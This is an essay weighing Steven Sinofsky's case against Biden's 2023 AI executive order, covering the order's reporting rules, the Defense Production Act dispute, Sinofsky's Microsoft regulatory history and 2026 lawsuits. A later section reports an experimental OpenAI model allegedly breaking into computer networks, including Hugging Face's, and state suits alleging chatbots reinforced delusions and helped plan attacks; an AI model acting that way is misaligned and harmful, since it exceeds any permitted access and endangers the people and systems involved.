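# Steven Sinofsky's case against Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

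## The order of October 2023 and Sinofsky's essays

Steven Sinofsky is a former president of Microsoft's Windows division who writes Hardcore Software, a newsletter about the technology industry. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of artificial intelligence. Within the week, Sinofsky published a long essay against it, *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He argued that the order regulated a technology too young for anyone to know its problems, that it bypassed Congress, and that it would hand the market to companies that were already large. He called it "a clear case of regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies had shaped the rules to their own advantage.

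The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* confirms. Sinofsky was still making versions of his argument against it in the autumn of 2026.

### What Biden ordered

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, so it must draw its authority from the Constitution or existing laws. Biden relied on two statutes for the parts that applied to private companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require reports from AI developers. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers in a declared emergency involving foreign threats, as the basis for planned rules on cloud computing.

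*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and Biden addressed nearly all of it to his own officials. The duties on companies are mainly in section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, known as a compute threshold.

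A developer over that line had to tell the government about its training plans and the security around them. It had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does) and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for such tests. Until then, companies had to report any testing they had already done on these dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

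Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. He also placed a duty on biologists indirectly, by telling agencies that fund life-science research to require grant-holders to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed a new framework for screening orders.

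Section 4.2 did not require a model to pass a test or a company to wait for permission to release it. A developer could have reported alarming results, released its model the next day, and still complied with the section. The White House obscured this in its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by stating that the measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public", which a duty to report cannot do.

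One of Sinofsky's sharper objections was that the order's definition of artificial intelligence, which Biden took from a 2020 statute written to fund AI research, would cover a spreadsheet that gave share-trading advice on a 1981 PC. That seems a fair reading of the definition, but the order used a much narrower one, for dual-use models, to determine who had to report to Commerce.

The rest of the order set agencies to work, mostly on deadlines of between 90 days and a year:

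- NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for building and testing AI systems safely, with the aim of "promoting consensus industry standards".
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Pentagon was to commission a study of the biological risks from the National Academies, and the Energy Department was to build tools for testing models.
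- Commerce was to hold a public consultation on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and report to the president on their risks and benefits.
- The State Department and Homeland Security were to speed up visas for AI specialists and review the immigration routes open to them.
- The attorney general was to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil-rights law where AI was involved, and to report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and forensics.
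- The health department was to set up a task force, and a programme to track clinical errors that AI caused. Other departments had tasks on transport and schools.

To coordinate this work, Biden created a White House AI Council. His deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and the order named 28 other officials as members, from the secretary of state to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden could only encourage them to act. As is customary, the order required agencies to stay within existing law and budgets, and it gave nobody a right to sue the government under it. The entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in the policy database AGORA classes the order as one that "primarily applies to the government, rather than the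 private sector".

That classification accurately describes what the order did when it was issued, but slightly understates the regulation it might have led to. The order required Homeland Security's report on weapons risks to include recommendations for regulating the training, release and use of models. It also directed officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines compulsory for the operators of critical infrastructure. Clauses like these supported Sinofsky's warning that the order's soft language would become "springboards for further regulations".

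### The case for the order

In the order's first section, Biden wrote that AI capabilities were advancing so fast that the United States had to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society". He described AI as holding "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and argued that the country could secure the benefits only by reducing the risks.

That reasoning is most persuasive when applied to the reporting rule. Section 2 of the order calls for standardised evaluations of AI systems, and for ways to understand and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". In 2023 the developers had most of the relevant knowledge and the government had very little. If officials did not know how dangerous the largest models were, requiring developers to share test results was a modest way to find out, and NIST's guidelines would make results comparable between companies. Sinofsky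 thought ignorance of the technology was a reason to wait, but on this view it was a reason to collect information early.

The administration held that some of AI's harms were already present. The White House pointed to discrimination in justice, healthcare and housing, and to companies' growing demand for personal data to train their systems. Sinofsky argued that discrimination is illegal with or without a computer. Biden agreed on that point, since the order states that new technology does not excuse anyone from existing legal obligations. They disagreed over whether agencies needed to do anything specific about AI to enforce those obligations.

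Supporters also presented the order as good for business. According to the fact sheet, more American AI startups had raised first-time capital in the previous year than startups in the next seven countries combined, and the order would give small developers technical assistance and researchers access to computing and data. The White House said the order built on voluntary commitments from 15 leading companies. It also called on Congress to pass a bipartisan privacy law and promised to pursue further AI legislation.

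Someone who thought the danger urgent could fairly have called the order too weak. It did not require licences for powerful models, and its reporting rule gave no official the power to halt a training run or block a release.

### Sinofsky at Microsoft

Sinofsky joined Microsoft in 1989 as a software design engineer and later oversaw six major releases of Office, according to SaaStr's speaker biography, *Steven Sinofsky*. He became president of the Windows division in 2009 and led the creation of Windows 7 and Windows 8, as the E-Commerce Times reported in *Former Windows Boss Sinofsky Resurfaces in VC World*. Microsoft (2012) announced his departure on 12 November 2012, about three weeks after Windows 8 launched. In 2013 he became a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), representing it on the boards of companies it has invested in. The a16z page *Steven Sinofsky*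 still lists him in that role.

The firm has an interest in AI policy. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz called parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). He and his co-founder Marc Andreessen later gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Sinofsky's essay on the order includes a note that the opinions are his alone.

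Working under regulators did much to shape Sinofsky's view of them. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 for adding a web browser to Windows, and the settlement put the company under continuing supervision. The European Commission pursued separate complaints. From 2006 Sinofsky was responsible for Windows' compliance in both cases, and he gives a long and still rather sore account of it in *Building Under Regulation*.

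European regulators first wanted Windows without its media player. Microsoft built such versions, the "N" editions, and bugs kept turning up for months because other parts of Windows and other companies' programs relied on the player. Hardly anyone wanted these editions, and PC makers did not want to sell a product that did less and might lead to more support calls.

The American settlement produced a control panel called "Set Programs and Defaults", where users could choose which browser, email program or media player Windows would open. Dozens of engineers worked on it. Sinofsky met monthly with a compliance team, which the court had ordered and Microsoft paid for, and over the years they reviewed hundreds of cases where Windows ignored a user's choice or changed it without asking. Software makers learned to pester people with requests to become the default, and Sinofsky calls the feature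 "crappy software" that never solved its problem.

European officials liked the tool enough to suggest extending it to nearly everything in Windows. Sinofsky once listed the candidates, including the calculator, the clock and printing, and they filled three columns of a slide. Microsoft instead offered the narrower "browser ballot", a screen that appeared on European PCs from about January 2010 and asked people to pick a web browser. Sinofsky designed it himself at home at night over several weeks, and recorded demonstration videos for the lawyers to show the regulators. A later service pack left the ballot out because a line of code checked for a version number greater than a certain value, instead of greater than or equal to it. Nobody at Microsoft noticed the drop in visits to the ballot's website, and another large fine followed.

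He most resented that none of it affected the real competition. He argues that Google's Chrome beat Internet Explorer because it was the better browser, and that by then Microsoft was losing in phones, search and web services, which the regulators were not looking at.

This account is one participant's memory, and Sinofsky warns that it is not a full history and that he may have some specifics wrong. A rival browser maker would tell it differently. It is also an imperfect guide to the 2023 order. The officials in his story were dealing with a company that courts had found to be a monopoly, and they changed how its product worked, while Biden asked AI developers for reports and left the design of their models alone. Sinofsky's complaint about timing also differs, because he holds that the browser regulators acted too late and the AI regulators too early. His rule that regulation "should be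 rooted in harm", which gives officials a definite target, connects the two cases. He contrasts that rule with the precautionary principle, the view that regulators may act against a plausible harm before anyone has shown that it occurs.

### The essays

Sinofsky numbers his newsletters, and several bear on AI regulation, but only one is squarely about the order.

The earliest essay is no. 203, *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything* (Sinofsky, 2023), which he first posted on Twitter and published on 19 April, six months before the order. In it he objected to the "race to declare the need to distinctly regulate AI software" when so much of what software does was already regulated. In the replies beneath the essay, one reader wondered whether medical AI might need extra rules so that doctors could trace its recommendations to evidence. Sinofsky answered that the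 physician is always accountable, and described an emergency-room imaging system in which two doctors record their opinions and the software serves as confirmation. To a reader who feared AI weapons, he replied that restrictions would leave the state with a monopoly on the technology, and that the US government had attempted the same with encryption.

No. 211, the essay on the order, goes through the text section by section and is less uniformly hostile than its title. Sinofsky granted that the weapons and cyberattack risks raised in the order were "quite worrisome and legitimate concerns of the government". He welcomed more immigration for technology workers, though he wanted Congress to reform the whole system instead of creating a separate route for AI workers. He thought much of the consumer section was routine, and he asked for stronger privacy laws, especially ones that bind the government.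 He also admitted that he did not know whether AI would become the next great computing platform. He described the essay as a technologist's view, not a legal analysis.

No. 215, *Building Under Regulation*, followed in January 2024. It covers the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest technology platforms, and the changes Apple was making to the iPhone to comply. Sinofsky compares the act to AI regulation, naming the precautionary principle as the main force behind both.

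Sinofsky returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, a year and a half after the order ended. No. 241 of his newsletter, *Hardcore Software*, published on 23 July, argues against government intervention in distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Four days later Andreessen Horowitz posted a podcast episode, *Steven Sinofsky* (2026), with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, in which he argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it and that existing laws might already cover many of the risks. No. 242, published on 30 August, argues that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but not the nature of the problem. No. 243, published on 29 September, discusses government control of AI itself and Washington's record of abusing technologies it controls, again using encryption as an example.

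## Was AI too new to regulate?

In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Sinofsky gives more space to timing than to either of his other two objections. He wrote that he judged the order by imagining himself in the 1970s, when the microprocessor and the database were new, and asking what would have happened if a president had issued a similar order then.

### The argument

Sinofsky starts with earlier computers. Many people feared them, and wrote books and made films about those fears, but as he remembers it, officials in Washington left inventors alone until something had gone wrong. "We regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have," he says.

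He then places the AI of 2023 on the same timeline, at about the maturity of the 1990 PC, which had 2 megabytes of memory and no networking, and hardly worked as intended. The most important similarity is that the faults were hard to fix. Engineers in 1990 knew that software had security holes, but a law forcing every PC to accept updates would have been useless, because they had no reliable way to deliver or test them. In 2023 chatbots made things up, or "hallucinated", and the best people in the field could not consistently diagnose or fix the problem. Sinofsky compares demanding trustworthy answers from chatbots to demanding "bug free" software in 1990, a demand he says he laughed at many times.

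A regulator who insists on acting anyway can either demand the impossible or cap something that can be counted. Sinofsky imagines a 1970s government limiting the clock speed of microprocessors, the size of internet data packets, or the size of any database not made by IBM. He also imagines one noticing that the biggest spreadsheets have 255 rows and deciding that people couldn't understand anything larger. That number came from the hardware of the day and would have been out of date within five years. He thought the order's compute threshold was the same sort of mistake.

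He would instead let people use the technology and find out what goes wrong. Spreadsheets had bugs, some terrible, but users learned to check the results and software makers worked hard on the arithmetic. His example of good timing is Trustworthy Computing, the security campaign that Bill Gates launched at Microsoft in 2002. By then the PC was 20 years old and Microsoft knew from experience what was failing.

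Much of this argument is sound. Sinofsky admires NIST, but he points out that a standards body works best when it has real-world experience to build on, and NIST had little in 2023. The "bug free" comparison fits the order badly, though, because Biden did not require chatbots to be truthful. A closer equivalent would have been requiring Microsoft in 1990 to tell the government which flaws it had found in its own software, which Microsoft would have hated but could have done.

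Trustworthy Computing is also an awkward example for him. Gates launched it in 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's server software the year before, so much of the company's experience came from attacks that harmed its customers. If 2023 corresponds to 1990, AI's equivalent of Trustworthy Computing would arrive in 2035.

### What the government did to computers

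Sinofsky writes that many officials would have loved to treat computers as munitions, and that fortunately they did not get their way. He is right about sales inside the United States, but he is wrong about exports. For decades the government required licences to sell fast computers to certain countries, and it set a numerical threshold for "fast". From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell military buyers in China or Russia a computer that could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second. For civilian buyers there, the threshold was 7 billion.

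Ordinary chips soon overtook these limits. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised them at least six times between 1993 and early 2002, eventually to 190,000 million for both kinds of buyer. In 1999 a new Apple desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple celebrated with a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

This supports Sinofsky on one point, since a limit that officials must rewrite every year or two resembles his rule about 255 rows. But officials did keep rewriting it, and the American computer industry did very well during that decade. The limits also applied only to foreign sales, so they aren't evidence of what a cap on building computers at home would have done. They are more useful for deciding how to write a threshold than whether to have one. Biden's threshold required a report, while the export rules required a licence, and Biden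 told the Commerce Department to keep his threshold up to date.

The database example is also incomplete. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and the Privacy Act in 1974, partly out of worry about computerised files on ordinary people. These laws governed what companies and agencies did with the records and did not limit the size of a database. That is roughly the approach Sinofsky favours, but Congress acted early in the technology's life and partly from fear of what was coming.

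Encryption is a much better case for him. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s American companies could generally export only products with short, weak keys. Netscape therefore offered a less secure version of its web browser abroad. The controls held back American software companies in foreign markets until lobbying by Bill Gates and others helped to loosen them in 1999, according to Pessimists Archive's *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars*, a newsletter article sympathetic to technologists. By about 2000 the Clinton administration had also dropped its push to control encryption inside the country, as Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* recounts. In 2015, long after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys.

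So a rule that officials justified by national security left the public less secure for about twenty years. Sinofsky emphasizes this, with good reason, but people who fought on the same side have since drawn other lessons from it. In the *NDSS keynote* for Signal, the encrypted messaging service, the speaker called it a mistake to have trusted industry and "the free market" in the 1990s while treating government as the only threat to people's rights.

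### Two replies from 2023

Ian Betteridge, a technology journalist, answered Sinofsky by pointing to rules in other sciences. He wrote that nobody will get a permit to run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that anyone who does experimental chemistry in a garage will get in trouble with the law. He said such rules stifle innovation and are "entirely justified" (quoted by Nick Heer in Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I*.). He added that an industry which promises to change the world should get used to having its innovation stifled a little.

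Sinofsky's essay had already offered something like an answer to Betteridge. He observes that the United States has many nuclear warheads and few nuclear power stations, and he blames the government for both. On his view, the rules that Betteridge takes for granted are a reason to be wary of regulation. Betteridge does show that societies often restrict research before an accident, so early regulation is not new to AI. He leaves open whether AI in 2023 was more like a reactor or a spreadsheet.

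Genetic engineering may be a fairer comparison than either. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for gene-splicing experiments in the laboratories it funded, although nobody was known to have been harmed by one. It began relaxing the rules within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than scientists had feared. The early rules did not prevent a large biotechnology industry from growing, probably because the agency was willing to loosen them.

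Heer replied directly to Sinofsky in *Managing ‘A.I.’ Risks*, on his technology blog Pixel Envy. He accepts that rules on a young industry will slow its growth, but he thinks waiting is worse, because by the time everyone agrees that the industry is mature, its largest companies can afford to write the laws. He also calls talk of a nascent industry "a little bit of a smokescreen", because some of the world's most valuable companies were building the technology. He suggests that rules officials could adjust quickly might even help, if customers came to see products from strict countries as more dependable.

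Sinofsky and Heer disagree sharply about facial recognition. Sinofsky complains that official disapproval has kept it out of homes and shops, where it might recognise a relative at the door or a regular customer, while the government still uses it at airports. Heer thinks it "desperately needs more aggressive regulation". Both men worry about the state's use of it, Sinofsky perhaps more than Heer.

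### No products, no problems

The weakest passage in the Hardcore Software essay is near the end, where Sinofsky writes that "we simply have no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". But one paragraph earlier, he mentions AI products that had been on the market for less than a year. Heer objected that OpenAI was already selling access to models he described as biased.

The claim that AI was too new to regulate is also hard to reconcile with what Sinofsky says about the dangers listed in the order, which were help with weapons of mass destruction, automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evasion of human control. He insists that even inferior models "already do these things", and that the internet does them without AI. If weak models were already doing these things, it was not too early to look into them.

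On a more charitable reading, Sinofsky may have meant that AI added nothing to existing dangers, much as an encyclopedia contains some chemistry that a poisoner could use. That would make the two passages consistent, but his point would then be a factual claim about how much more a model helps someone than a search engine does. Nobody knew the answer in 2023, and the order's test results and the Homeland Security study were ways to find out. The claim was also never very plausible for some of the dangers on the list. The internet of 2023 held plenty of advice on hacking, but it did not search for new flaws by itself or deceive the people in charge of it.

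Sinofsky's argument about the speed of AI progress has a similar problem. He states that AI is not advancing at the exponential rates of microprocessors under Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the next paragraph he says that nobody has a reliable measure of AI's capabilities, let alone of how fast they are changing. If that is true, he could not have known how AI's pace compared with that of microprocessors.

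### Whether existing law was enough

Sinofsky also says he has long maintained that existing regulations already cover every use of AI, an argument that does not depend on how new the technology is. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot escape liability by blaming the computer, and the same goes for an architect or a building inspector. He thinks treating AI as special would do harm because cautious professionals would avoid it, insurers would charge more to cover it, and lawyers would look for people to sue.

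Sinofsky also complained that the order's definition of AI would cover a 1981 spreadsheet. The definition includes machine systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Biden took it from a research-funding law, where loose wording could at worst waste some money. In a document addressed to regulators, the same wording could affect what people were allowed to build. Sinofsky was right that the definition was a poor choice, though it did not determine who had to report to Commerce. Heer similarly complains that "A.I." can mean a chatbot, a self-driving car or old software with a new label, so a call to regulate it means very little.

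Events in 2026 gave the existing-law argument its best support. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's general law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law, including public nuisance, and expressly disclaims any federal claim. Florida prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

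Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They too allege breaches of consumer protection law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Each sued in its own courts, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They accuse the company of building a chatbot that wins users' trust and then reinforces their delusions, gives them dangerous medical advice and helps some of them plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

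None of these states needed an AI statute to sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption." The group is not a natural ally of Sinofsky's, but it agrees with him on this point.

The allegations in these suits are still unproven, and winning the suits would not prove that existing law is sufficient. A consumer protection case usually starts after someone has been harmed, and Florida alleges harms that include deaths. Many of the officials who use these laws also want new ones. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes how other states could copy Kentucky's case under their own statutes, and reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

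Someone who shares Sinofsky's optimism might have a different worry about leaving everything to the courts. *Steelmanning AI Policy with the AI Rosetta Stone* (Snover, 2026) argues that a court is good at measuring one person's loss but terrible at weighing it against everyone else's benefits. If so, relying on old liability law might restrain AI more clumsily than a well-designed rule would.

### Computer security in 2026

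By the summer of 2026 the "no problems" claim was out of date. In July an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks over several days, including that of the AI company Hugging Face. Fifteen states then demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They had to ask OpenAI for the kind of information that Biden's reporting rule might have given the government beforehand. The consumer suits also came to include a complaint about "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

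Sinofsky did not change his mind. Andreessen Horowitz titled the July podcast episode by Sinofsky and colleagues "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". A month later, Sinofsky titled his essay no. 242, on the speed and scale of AI attacks, "Armageddon by Anthropomorphism".

Some security specialists largely agree with Sinofsky that the fundamental problem in security has not changed. Jack Cable, who worked on the US government's "Secure by Design" guidance, thinks nearly all the flaws that the leading models find belong to familiar types. AI Engineer (2026) reports his view that developers have known for decades how to prevent the most important ones. In CRN's *Microsoft’s Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks*, Lefferts, a Microsoft security executive, says both that autonomous attacks completely change the game "because of speed and scale" and that it is "the same game".

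Others place more emphasis on what AI changes. Lefferts's colleague David Weston argued in an August 2026 conference talk, "The End of Rare", that defenders have always relied on exploitable flaws being scarce and that AI is making them abundant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026). Sinofsky's own firm, a16z, wants Congress to pass AI legislation, and its *Cyber Resilience in an AI World* presents protection against catastrophic cyber risks as one pillar of the firm's plan.

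Sinofsky could accept Weston's point and still say that the problem is the same in nature, because an attacker with AI breaks in by finding flaws in software, as hackers always have. But speed and scale often make a rule necessary. People travelled by road long before there were cars, and speed limits came in because cars were faster. If AI makes attacks cheap, far more people can afford to try one.

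### How to tell when it is time

Sinofsky's argument implies a test for when to regulate AI, though he does not state it. A rule is timely once AI has caused a harm or made one much worse, and existing law cannot deal with it soon enough. The fault must also be measurable, and engineers must have a remedy that the rule could require.

Computer security comes close to passing the test. The Hugging Face breach is a real harm if the states have described it correctly, and specialists such as Cable can already sort the flaws that models find into types, which is a start on measurement. Existing law punishes hackers, but it is less clear what the law requires of a company before it runs a model that can hack. The remedy is doubtful. If Cable is right, the most useful rule might be one that makes all software safer without mentioning AI, which would fit Sinofsky's view. If losses from hacking stayed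 flat while the models improved, that would also support him. If breaches kept rising at companies that had fixed the familiar flaws, or if tests before release had predicted the incidents that followed, the case for rules on the models themselves would be hard to reject.

Evidence about biological weapons would have to come from experiments, since nobody wants to wait for the harm. The obvious experiment would give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. A large gap would refute Sinofsky's claim that the internet already does all these things, and no gap would support it.

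One paper, discussed on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, takes a position between Sinofsky's and Biden's. It recommends that governments build up the expertise to regulate AI well and hold off on detailed rules until they need them. Much of the 2023 order fits that recommendation, including the consultations, the test guidelines and the reports. The evidence since then suggests that those parts came at about the right time and that Sinofsky's argument is stronger against the compulsory rules he feared would follow. In 2023 he said that anyone who believed there was already enough evidence for such rules should take it to Congress.

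## Was an executive order the wrong instrument?

Sinofsky advises taking the evidence to Congress because he has a low opinion of executive orders, whichever president signs them. He raises three objections to them before discussing the content of Biden's.

### The objections

Sinofsky argues that presidents who govern by order are "focused on what can be regulated" and lose sight of what should be. A president without the votes for a new law has to find a usable power in existing ones. The immigration section is his best example, because he liked its aim and thought nearly everyone in technology would too. But Congress sets the number of visas, so Biden could only tell officials to process AI specialists' applications faster and reinterpret the existing categories. Sinofsky predicted that every technology company would rewrite its job advertisements to make the jobs sound like AI work. The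 weakness of the method became clearer in September 2025, when Trump, also without a vote in Congress, put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers.

Sinofsky also objects that executive orders escape scrutiny. Outsiders can't easily discover who suggested what in an order, because it arrives finished, without the trail of hearings, drafts and votes that a bill leaves. He writes "I have no idea" about the origin of the order's compute threshold. His complaint is fair as applied to the drafting but weaker as applied to what followed, since agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before it binds anyone.

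A later president can also reverse an executive order. Trump cancelled a batch of Obama's orders on his first day and Biden cancelled a batch of Trump's, and different people cheered each time. Sinofsky compares this to building a product under the constant threat of a reorganisation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the same point to Congress in March 2024, saying another president could change an order "with the stroke of a pen".

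Sinofsky's complaint that the next president can reverse an executive order is hard to reconcile with his argument that AI was too new for anyone to regulate well. If he is right about the timing, an order is less dangerous than a statute, which may remain in force decades after the reasons for it have gone. A compute threshold set by Congress would have been like his 255-row spreadsheet limit, but harder to remove. He might answer that Congress would have passed nothing, and that this would have been the right outcome. That is a reasonable position, but it is more an argument for leaving AI alone than for the democratic process.

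### What courts can do

Sinofsky goes too far when he says that nobody challenges an order on its constitutionality, only on whether the president overreached under "some hardly connected law". In April 1952, to avert a steel strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

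Courts hear challenges to what an executive order does, as well as to the president's power to issue it. Sinofsky could reply that *Youngstown* was about who may make the law, and that the justices never weighed whether seizing the mills was wrong in itself. But his essay also mentions Trump's 2017 travel ban, which opponents attacked as religious discrimination. The Supreme Court considered that argument before ruling against them in 2018.

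Sinofsky is closer to the truth about the ordinary case, which usually depends on how broadly an old statute can be read. According to *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to do so. Biden's reporting rule therefore depended on the Defense Production Act.

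### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the start of the Korean War. Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, Title III lets him pay for new productive capacity, and Title VII lets him demand information from companies. Biden used the Title VII power, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), though the order cited only the Act as a whole.

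Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest case against this at a House hearing on 21 March 2024. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) draws on Sinofsky's essay to criticize the order's definition of AI and gives three reasons why the Act could not support the reporting rule.

His best reason is that the Act exists to get things produced. The Commerce Department normally uses the Act's information-gathering power to find out whether industry can supply the armed forces, often before the government spends money to expand a weak supplier. Biden was not responding to a shortage of AI. Chilson thought that using the Act this way would mainly produce "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy alone. Thierer told the same hearing that the order turned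 a law meant to encourage production "on its head", and cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general complained that the order was about regulating technology.

Chilson's constitutional argument adds less. He says Congress was considering AI bills, 78 by one count, and that the president could not pre-empt its decision. But a pending bill does not suspend a power that Congress granted earlier. Biden's power to demand the reports depended on whether the Act covered them, regardless of what Congress was considering.

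His third reason, that the Act is an emergency power and there was no emergency, was popular with politicians. Senator Mike Rounds made the same argument in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Legally, this is the weakest of his three reasons. The Act does not generally require the president to declare an emergency before using it, and Morrison Foerster point out that its definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has reauthorised it 53 times, which suggests that it is not reserved for emergencies.

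The administration's answer, as Politico reported it, was that the threat AI posed to national security justified using the Act. A reasonable version of this argument is that the Pentagon and its contractors were going to depend on a few companies' models, so the security and reliability of those models affected the defence industry's capacity. That justifies requiring companies to report test results and how they protect model weights fairly well, but it is less convincing for a company that sells nothing to the government.

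Democrats at the hearing relied more on Congress's failure to act. Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that when one branch does not act, it "creates a vacuum that almost demands the other [branches] act", according to Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction*. A witness from the libertarian Cato Institute disputed the premise in her statement, *White House Overreach on AI*, noting that members had introduced numerous bills and that almost every committee seemed to have held a hearing. Both descriptions were accurate, since Congress was very busy with AI but passed no general law on it.

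Connolly's argument has more legal support than it seems to. In a famous separate opinion in *Youngstown*, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that inertia in Congress may sometimes "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone. But Jackson was describing what happens in practice, and he voted against Truman.

No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act authorized the order's reporting requirement. The foundation of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, sued in January 2024, but only for government records on the order that it had requested in November and not received. Lawyers who studied the question disagreed. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, put the Act among the most promising existing powers over advanced AI, but said a full system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. A 2026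 Lawfare article argued that governing AI models through Title VII of the Act runs counter to the marginal role Congress intended for it. The critics probably had the better reading of the Act's purpose, but Biden's reading of its text was defensible and might have been enough to support a reporting requirement.

### What the agencies delivered

Sinofsky called it "a safe bet" that by the order's deadlines, which he gave as 100, 180 or 270 days, the White House would have an inbox full of recommendations to curtail AI, at least in the private sector.

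Chilson counted 136 separate deliverables in the order, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. In October 2024 the White House said agencies had finished more than a hundred actions on schedule. Most of the resulting documents were advisory. NIST published voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI and on writing secure software for it. The Labor Department issued principles for employers, and the housing department explained how existing discrimination law applies to software that screens tenants.

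Sinofsky feared that the order would be used to attack open-source AI, so the most important test was the Commerce Department's July 2024 report on open-weight models. Officials recommended against restricting the release of model weights. They assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines already allow. They found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. They advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if it changed.

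The agency's position was close to what Sinofsky had asked for, and the agency even used his own comparison with what people could already find on the internet. He could fairly say that it did not rule out later controls. Still, the agency had been invited to propose limits on the technology he most wanted to protect, and it had declined to do so.

The toughest restrictions fell on the government. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to put safeguards around any AI that affected people's rights or safety, such as testing it and watching for discrimination. Agencies that could not comply by December had to stop using the tool unless they got an extension or a waiver. Sinofsky had complained that Biden worried too little about officials using AI on innocent people. The budget office's rules addressed part of this complaint, but they exempted national-security systems, where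 many of his fears would apply.

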